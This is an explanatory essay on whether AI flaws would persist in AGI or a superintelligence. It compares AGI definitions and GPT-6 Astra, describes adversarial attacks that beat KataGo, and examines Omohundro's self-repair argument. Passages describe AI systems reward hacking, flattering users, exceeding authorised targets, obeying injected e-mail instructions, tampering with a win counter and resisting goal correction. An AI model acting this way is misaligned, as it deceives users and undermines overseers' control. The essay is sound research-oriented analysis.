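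The same access lets models find and repair flaws. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) states the optimistic view in its title. OpenAI's goblin investigation is a modest practical example. The company's coding agent, Codex, helped compare answers with and without the creatures, which exposed the faulty reward. Hidden traits may also be detectable. Amjith and colleagues developed a method that translates the changes in a student's parameters into words, and it identified the trait of nearly every student without seeing the training data.

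A student model can also outperform its teacher. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already been trained on the task. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models combined their existing knowledge with what they learned from the labels, and they improved most when their mistakes differed from their teacher's.

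Automated repair has a similar limit. Codex could help find the goblin reward because employees had already noticed the word and knew what to look for. A model that has to find unknown flaws in its successor will probably miss many of the flaws they share. Developers can reduce that risk by adding checks that don't depend on a similar model's judgement, such as human review, programs that test the answers, or models that make different mistakes.

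## Could a system with these flaws be artificial general intelligence?

If developers and their models keep missing the same flaws, a future system could match people at nearly everything and still invent facts or follow instructions hidden in an e-mail. Whether such a system would count as artificial general intelligence depends on the definition, and the main definitions differ on which flaws matter.

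### Ten abilities with ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a machine with a well-educated adult on ten abilities. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests relate to each other. The list leaves out physical skills. Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a system with all 100 counts as AGI.

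| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score is a poor basis for forecasting when models will reach 100. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and if later models kept up that pace, they would reach 100 in early 2029. But 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacks are for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it scored no higher than GPT-4.

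Four of the points for retrieval depend on not hallucinating, and neither model got any of them. To earn them, a system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of SimpleQA's questions without search or other tools. Even GPT-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half of those questions, hallucinated far more often than that. A system could pass without knowing more facts by declining to answer, but if it declined everything, it would lose points for general knowledge.

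The tests of memory storage take place in a new session, so the system can't look back at the earlier conversation. In one test, a person teaches the system a named cipher and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, asks it to encrypt a message with that cipher. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the usual workarounds, long prompts in place of memory and web searches in place of accurate recall, as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness.

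Several other flaws would not lower a system's score. None of the ten abilities covers sycophancy, reward hacking or resistance to hostile input, so a system could score 100 and still flatter its users or cheat on a coding task. Occasional mistakes on easy questions might not lower the score either, since many of the pass marks are averages, such as 90% on a set of algebra problems.

The total can also hide a serious gap, such as GPT-5's inability to form lasting memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points but no lasting memory would in effect have amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores. Multiplying the scores and taking the tenth root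 instead would make the total zero if any one score were zero. Both models would then score zero, which would hide GPT-5's progress.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that the definition requires a system to cover ten areas but not to cope with unfamiliar conditions. The paper does credit the definition with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that a developer can't choose a favourable subset afterwards.

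Nobody seems to have published an official score for a newer model. In August 2026, the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used scores from the original paper.

### Percentiles, jobs and reliability

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade systems by how they compare with people. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. An "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that systems from around 2024 were rated only "Emerging AGI" on this scale, the level below Competent.

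According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do and disregard how it does it. Hallucination therefore matters only to the extent that it lowers performance. If a model makes mistakes in 5% of medical summaries and the median doctor in 6%, the model passes on that task, even if the model invents facts and the doctor leaves them out. Morris and colleagues expect this performance only on "most" tasks, so a system could be very bad at following a line through a tangle and still qualify. However, they also expect a general system to learn new skills, so one that couldn't do this might fail however well it performed on familiar work.

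OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A system working for an accounting firm could still qualify if it sometimes misremembered invoice numbers but checked each one against a database, and it could keep notes in place of a lasting memory. But if it might obey a payment instruction planted in a supplier's e-mail, the firm couldn't let it use the bank account unsupervised. The Charter's definition is therefore more lenient about memory and recall than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and stricter about hostile input.

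A purely financial definition would be more lenient still. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, a flaw would matter only if customers refused to pay for a system that had it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the definition because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

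Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, defined AGI in 2022 as any flexible and general intelligence whose resourcefulness and reliability are comparable to or better than a human's. Under this definition, frequent hallucination or inconsistency on easy tasks would disqualify a system, but errors no more common than a person's would not.

Marcus quotes a practical test suggested by François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles. Under this test, we have AGI when it is no longer easy to think of problems that ordinary people can solve without training and AI models can't. On Humanity's First Exam, each of the top five models could answer every question correctly at least once in four tries. Those questions are therefore within the models' abilities, and inconsistency alone wouldn't make them fail Chollet's test, though it might make them fail Marcus's.

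| Definition | Flaws that would disqualify a system | Flaws that might not |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Hallucination, no lasting memory, weak perception | Sycophancy, reward hacking, openness to hostile input |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | Inability to learn new skills, or poor results on most tasks | Any flaw that affects only a minority of tasks |
| OpenAI's Charter | Anything that requires constant supervision | Gaps that search, notes or other software can fill |
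| Marcus | Errors more common than a person's | Errors no more common than a person's |

### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* says that days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best.

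The case for calling Astra AGI is that it can do many kinds of tasks with little help. OpenAI says that, given a goal, Astra can fill out forms, research a topic, build a website and fix software largely on its own. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares these claims with the Charter. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks.

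These figures show progress, but they don't include the comparison with human workers that the Charter's definition requires. The independent evidence is mixed. Live Science reports that on Artificial Analysis's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Astra ranked well below where Sol had ranked.

Autonomy also requires a system to stay within its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test, and it later abandoned the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

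The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public who had played the same games. With the harness adapted to OpenAI's system, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This contradicted the foundation's prediction that people would remain more efficient even after models learned to solve the games.

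The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI because, as it had said when it launched the test, a perfect score wouldn't be proof. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. The foundation also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the foundation's neutral harness, where Astra did much worse. That harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Astra's near-perfect score therefore depended on software that helped it remember, which Hendrycks and colleagues might well call a contortion.

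Their definition also gives little weight to the skill they relate to ARC-AGI-3, which they call adaptation. Adaptation means working out an unstated rule from feedback and dropping it when the rule changes. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, but the skill is worth only 1 point out of 100.

Others in the field disagreed just as sharply. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus said that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in his own definition. More benchmark scores alone won't settle the disagreement, because Huang and Marcus could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

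### Can the current approach get there?

Some researchers believe systems like today's can't become AGI, so an eventual AGI might not have the same flaws. LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that an AGI must be able to predict the results of its actions, plan and remember. Marcus calls today's models "broad, shallow intelligence". He says they can attempt almost any problem but often repeat the language of a good answer without working through the concepts behind it.

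Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, adds that language models produce true and false statements in the same way, by reconstructing likely words, and never check their facts. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, also traced hallucination to next-token training in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), but thought that partial remedies might not require a very different network. Goertzel's view fits later evidence better. Agents now search for sources and test their own code, so Marcus's "never" is too strong, and hallucination rates differ widely between models that all learned by predicting tokens.

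Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a narrower objection. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise much worse than people. He described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains. He compared such models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but may do less well in a career than a student who practised for 100 hours and has better judgement. He thinks progress now depends on new research ideas as well as more computing power. If he is right, an AGI would need a better way of learning, and might not have the flaws that come from narrow practice.

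His view was common among researchers at the time. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was about scaling, and developers have also changed how they train models and what tools they give them. A researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI to develop from today's systems. The survey also came before most of the progress on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, so opinions may have changed.

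Other researchers expect more work of the same kind to close the remaining gaps. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, agreed with Chollet in 2025 that AGI hadn't arrived, but thought it might in the coming years. Hendrycks and colleagues list hallucination and continual learning among the barriers developers still have to overcome. They suggest a small added module for memory that keeps adjusting a model's weights as it gains experience. An AGI built this way could inherit everything else from its predecessor, including any habits that came from human ratings or faulty rewards.

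If a new design succeeded instead, it would remove only the flaws that came from the old one. Developers would still have to decide what to reward, and they might still use a language model to let the system talk to people. So even if LeCun and Marcus are right about the route to AGI, the resulting system could still show sycophancy or reward hacking.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that AGI already exists, even with these flaws. They use a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and want to judge machines as we judge other people, by what they say and do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence: basic conversation, expert performance such as gold-medal results in olympiads, and revolutionary discoveries.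 Chen, Belkin and colleagues conclude that leading models meet the first two levels, and point out that few people meet the third.

Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on many separate tasks isn't general intelligence, and that the commentary has changed the meaning of AGI. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to the commentary's functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does. Tim Maudlin gave a classic counterexample in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous. A big enough table of questions and answers could produce all the right replies, but nobody would call the table intelligent.

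Maudlin's example challenges the idea that a system must be intelligent if it gives good answers, but it doesn't help decide whether bad answers count against a system. The commentary's comparison with human error is more relevant to that question.

### People make mistakes too

Chen, Belkin and colleagues reply to the objection about hallucination by pointing out that people also have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently. If a single confident falsehood ruled out general intelligence, no human would have it. They also say hallucination is becoming less common.

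How often people and models err depends heavily on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than human raters on Humanity's First Exam, but adults did far better than the best model of late 2025 on BabyVision. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance, so no overall error rate can settle the question.

A similar error rate can also do more harm if the errors are harder to find. A commenter on Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their answers may be weak. Some models now decline most questions they would get wrong, so the commenter exaggerated in claiming that a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. But the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on GAIA were still poor at telling their successes from their failures.

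Suppose a person writes 1,000 reports, gets 50 wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful, including 40 of the wrong ones. A colleague who checks those 100 leaves 10 errors. If a model gets only 30 of 1,000 wrong but its confidence doesn't indicate which ones, a colleague who checks any 100 will find about 3 errors and leave 27, so more errors remain even though the model made fewer.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 offices each have a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule. If the offices rely on different people who err independently, about 10 will get it wrong, and rarely more than 20. If they all rely on one model that reads the rule the same way every time, there is a 99% chance that none gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of errors is the same, but if every office is wrong, there may be none left to notice the problem. Real copies fall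 between these cases, because some of their errors vary from run to run. People share misconceptions too, but in the forecasting study described earlier, the errors of three leading chatbots were much more alike than people's usually are.

Marcus rejects the comparison for another reason. The goal of AGI, he writes, isn't to recreate humans, and nobody would want a machine that reproduced human lying. An engineer could reasonably require a safe product to be more reliable than humans, but if we used that standard to test for general intelligence, people would fail.

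People and models may differ most in how they learn from correction. A new employee who gets a client's name wrong will usually remember it after one reminder. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system has to apply a user's correction a week later without being reminded. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any points for this kind of memory, and saved notes only partly make up for the lack of it.

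Chen, Belkin and colleagues reply to a related objection, that models need far more data than children do. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true as long as the rules stay the same. If they change, the fast learner will probably be good again much sooner, and most jobs change more often than chess does.

Models have one advantage over people, which is that when a developer corrects a mistake, every copy can receive the correction at once, while a hospital has to train each new nurse separately. But the developer first has to hear about the mistake and find a fix that doesn't damage something else. Until then, each user may have to correct the same error in every new conversation.

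## Would a superintelligence be free of them?

Many people expect a superintelligence to be able to find and correct its own mistakes, without needing users to report them or developers to fix them. Nobody has built one to test, so the closest available evidence comes from programs that already far surpass people at a single task.

### A champion that loses to a simple trick

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, a free program that plays much better than any human, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses both to explore what might happen next. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. KataGo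 learned mainly by playing against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. This adversary started with random parameters and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so it didn't pick up KataGo's style. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

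The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost the next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. It beat the original KataGo in all 1,000 games without search and in 973 of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 36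 of 50 games.

The adversary loses to amateurs because it has little skill at Go beyond this trick, and people can easily see the danger to the ring. The trick doesn't require superhuman calculation. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone.

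For most of a game it loses this way, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

### Three attempts to repair it

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. Each stopped the original adversary almost completely, but each time the team could train a new adversary that won often, even when the repaired program used 65,536 search visits per move.

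| Repair | What changed | Original adversary | New adversary at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at most a few in a thousand, from such positions | Never won | Won 56% |
| Arms race | For nine rounds, an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them | Rarely won | Won 42% |
| Different architecture | A vision transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network | Won 2.5% (at 512 visits) | Won 78% |

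More training on ring positions didn't stop adversaries from beating KataGo. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary of the work, reports an adversary's win rate of 27% at 65,536 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network. The 56% in the table is a newer adversary's win rate against the May 2024 network, which had been trained on more of these positions.

The arms race did make attacks trained with little computing power less effective. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another won 42% at 65,536 visits, but training it took 26% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

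The third repair replaced the convolutional network with a transformer to test whether the network's design caused the flaw. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, so it might judge whether stones are safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. A transformer's attention can connect distant points directly. The team's transformer played at about the level of top professionals, but the ring trick still beat it. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may never explore certain positions.

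KataGo's developer gave a similar explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns from ordinary capturing races doesn't carry over to them well enough. Rings also differ in size, in the state of the stones inside and in many other ways, so learning to handle one kind leaves many others to learn.

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has since done better on one test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that this design reduced the probability of falling for the trick in 24 recorded games from 70.4% to 23.9%. But recorded games don't test whether an attacker could adapt to the new design, and Tseng and colleagues' repairs had also stopped the old attack. KataGo now has transformer networks too, which the Go analysis company AI Sensei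 describes as significantly stronger in *Transformers are here*. Strength in ordinary games is weak evidence of resistance to this trick, because KataGo was already strong in ordinary games when it fell for it.

Programs for games other than Go can also be exploited. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that closely matched programs for a card game differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training with methods designed for two players made programs for the fighting game *Street Fighter* harder to exploit, but they could still be exploited.

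### What a Go program can't do

The Go program KataGo shows that a system can far surpass people on average and still make a gross error that an amateur would avoid. Go also offers favourable conditions for training out such errors, since it allows only a limited number of moves and every practice game is against an opponent trying to win. A superintelligence could therefore have similar blind spots.

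But KataGo's parameters don't change between games, so it will keep losing to the same trick. A human champion who lost twice to a beginner would study the games and stop building rings. A superintelligence could presumably do the same, and might also retrain itself or write a separate program to check for rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest a limited version of this, a defence that updates the program while an adversary is still learning to exploit it, but they didn't test one.

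The Go experiments are therefore better evidence of what a superintelligence might be like when its training ends than of what it would be like after a year of trying to improve itself.

### The argument for self-repair

The idea that machines will improve on their own design is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

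Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, added a motive. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to improve itself, because an improvement helps with everything it does afterwards. Applied to the flaws of language models, the argument goes like this:

1. Flaws reduce a system's success at most goals.
2. A sufficiently capable system can find its flaws and fix them.
3. A system that pursues a goal will make the changes that help it succeed.
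4. A superintelligence will therefore fix its flaws.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of circular preferences. Suppose a system prefers Chicago to Memphis, New York to Chicago, and Memphis to New York. If it pays $10 for each move to a city it prefers, three moves bring it back to where it started, $30 poorer. Evolution removes such weaknesses only when a competitor exploits them, but a system that can examine its own design could look for all of them in advance.

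According to the expected utility theorem, the mathematics behind this example, an agent can avoid such losses only by acting as if it had one fixed scale of preferences and one set of probabilities, which it updates as evidence comes in. The theorem requires those probabilities to be consistent, but not accurate. A consistent agent could still be wrong about somebody's birthday, so the case for removing false beliefs has to rest on the premises above.

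### Can a system see its own flaws?

The second premise is doubtful when a system has to check its work with the same faculty that made the mistake. Someone who thinks "seperate" is the correct spelling will miss the error however often they reread the page. KataGo's search has this problem. It examines millions of continuations, but it judges the resulting positions with the same network, which misjudges rings of stones. Wang and colleagues found that more search made KataGo harder to beat, but it could still be beaten. Models that check other models' work have a similar problem when both make the same errors.

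However, a system can discover a flaw without being able to see it directly. The adversary began with no knowledge of Go strategy or KataGo's weaknesses, and kept whatever won. This exposed a weakness that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited in the years that enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo. A superintelligence could train adversaries against copies of itself in the same way, with far more computing power.

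Tseng and colleagues' arms race was a small version of this, and nine rounds did not exhaust the possible attacks. They still think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure, because training against a known attack takes little computing power. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

Self-repair needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. In Go, the rules determine who won, but no program can settle whether a prison sentence is just. Self-repair should therefore work best for errors in calculation, programming and prediction, where the result eventually shows whether the system was right.

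### Would it want to fix them?

Even if a system can find a flaw, fixing it may not be worthwhile. Omohundro says that a self-improving system will have an incentive to remove its irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Suppose an error occurs once in 100,000 tasks and wastes 10 hours of computing each time. A repair that takes 500 hours of computing would need 5 million tasks to save as much time as it used.

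KataGo's training involved a trade-off of this kind. Its developer used only a small share of ring positions because he wanted to preserve its strength in normal games. Another of its weaknesses involves a rule against repeating an earlier board position. According to the developer, the exact version of this rule matters in well under 0.1% of positions, and the network's predictions don't change even in those. Ignoring the rule therefore hardly weakens KataGo in ordinary play. But one of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries deliberately created a position where the rule mattered and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

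An attacker can turn an error that would occur once in a million games into one that occurs in almost every game. Repairing such errors is therefore much more valuable to a system that expects attacks, as a superintelligence that handled money or military secrets would have to. A rare error that nobody can exploit, such as a wrong date in an obscure biography, might remain indefinitely.

The first premise fails for a different reason when the flaw is in the goal itself. Omohundro imagines a chess robot that keeps count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to win games, it has no reason to change the count, but if its goal is to make the count as high as possible, its best strategy is to change the count and never play chess. The designer would see this as a serious flaw, but it would not be a flaw by the robot's own standard.

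Sycophancy and reward hacking could survive in a superintelligence. If training gives it the goal of winning approval, flattery would serve that goal whenever people didn't notice it. Greater intelligence would make the system better at flattering people without giving it a reason to stop.

Such a system might also resist correction. Changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve its current ones, so Omohundro expects almost all systems to protect their goals. He allows a few exceptions, such as a system that adopts a desire for revenge to deter enemies.

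This outcome depends on the goal. If a superintelligence's goal were to do what its developers intended, evidence that it had misunderstood them would give it a reason to change its behaviour. Developers would then need to get only that one goal right, but they would have to use the same imperfect measures they use in training today. The self-repair argument doesn't address this problem, because it takes the system's goals as given.

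### Does intelligence bring consistency?

The third premise is that a superintelligence would pursue its goals consistently enough to work on its own flaws. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, doubts that intelligence brings such consistency. He points out that people, apparently the most intelligent animals, have conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. He proposes a "hot mess theory" in which more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, so that a single fixed goal explains less of their behaviour.

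He tested this by surveying 14 colleagues and acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 animals and other organisms, people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell them his theory. The living creatures, organisations and models that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

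Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study. It measured the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds, who disagreed widely about coherence. A crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand less of what it is trying to do. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub finds the essay's arguments too weak to support its conclusions. A commenter on the notes adds that the process that produces AI is very different from the one that produced animals and humans, so a trend among living things need not extend to superintelligence.

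Later measurements haven't settled the question. Hägele and colleagues measured coherence by the share of a model's errors that is random, rather than by opinions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this share doesn't measure coherence in the relevant sense, because a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein also describes how a less coherent system could still achieve more. He treats a system's effectiveness as roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with an ability of 100 that applies 30% of it would have an effectiveness of 30, while one with an ability of 10 that applies 80% would have an effectiveness of 8. The first system might therefore repair more of its flaws, although it would also waste much more effort and might undo some of its own repairs.

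He also concedes that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as people may do when they form organisations with a clear mission. In that case, inconsistency would be one of the flaws a superintelligence could fix. It would need only some consistency to begin with, just as a forgetful person can still write a checklist and follow it most of the time.

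The hot mess theory gives reason to doubt that self-repair would be automatic or complete, but much weaker reason to think it would fail altogether.

### Limits that no repair removes

Some mistakes come from limits that apply to any machine, including a superintelligence. The first three rows of the table describe such limits, and the last three describe flaws that engineers can remove or have already removed.

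| Obstacle | Example | What a superintelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| No program can answer every question of this kind | Deciding whether any given program will eventually stop | Answer the cases it can prove and abstain on the rest |
| Nobody observed the fact and no trace remains | How a coin landed in ancient Rome | Say that each side has a 50% chance |
| A perfect answer seems to need too much computation | The best move in every Go position | Play very well but not perfectly |
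| The program has a bad rule for ending a game | KataGo passed while behind on points | Forbid such passes, as Wang and colleagues did |
| The network is poor at reading long sequences | Go programs misread "ladders", zigzag chases across the board | Supply the answer as an extra input, as KataGo's developer did |
| The network is poor at exact calculation | A language model miscounts letters | Run a short program that counts them |

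The halting problem in the first row also limits self-repair. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's results have a particular property, unless all programs have the property or all lack it. A superintelligence therefore can't have a test that correctly approves or rejects every possible new version of itself. It could limit itself to changes it can prove safe, but it would then have to reject some good ones.

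Go is hard to play perfectly because it has about 10^172 possible positions. A computer that had examined 10^30 positions every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^48. There may be shortcuts, but nobody knows one that gives perfect play on a full-sized board. Wang and colleagues therefore expect any Go program to have weak spots.

But that limit doesn't explain why KataGo loses to the ring trick. Amateurs can't play perfect Go either, yet they see the danger. KataGo's error comes from how it learned, and a better method could in principle remove it. Similarly, a superintelligence would still not know many things, but no known limit would force it to present a guess as a fact.
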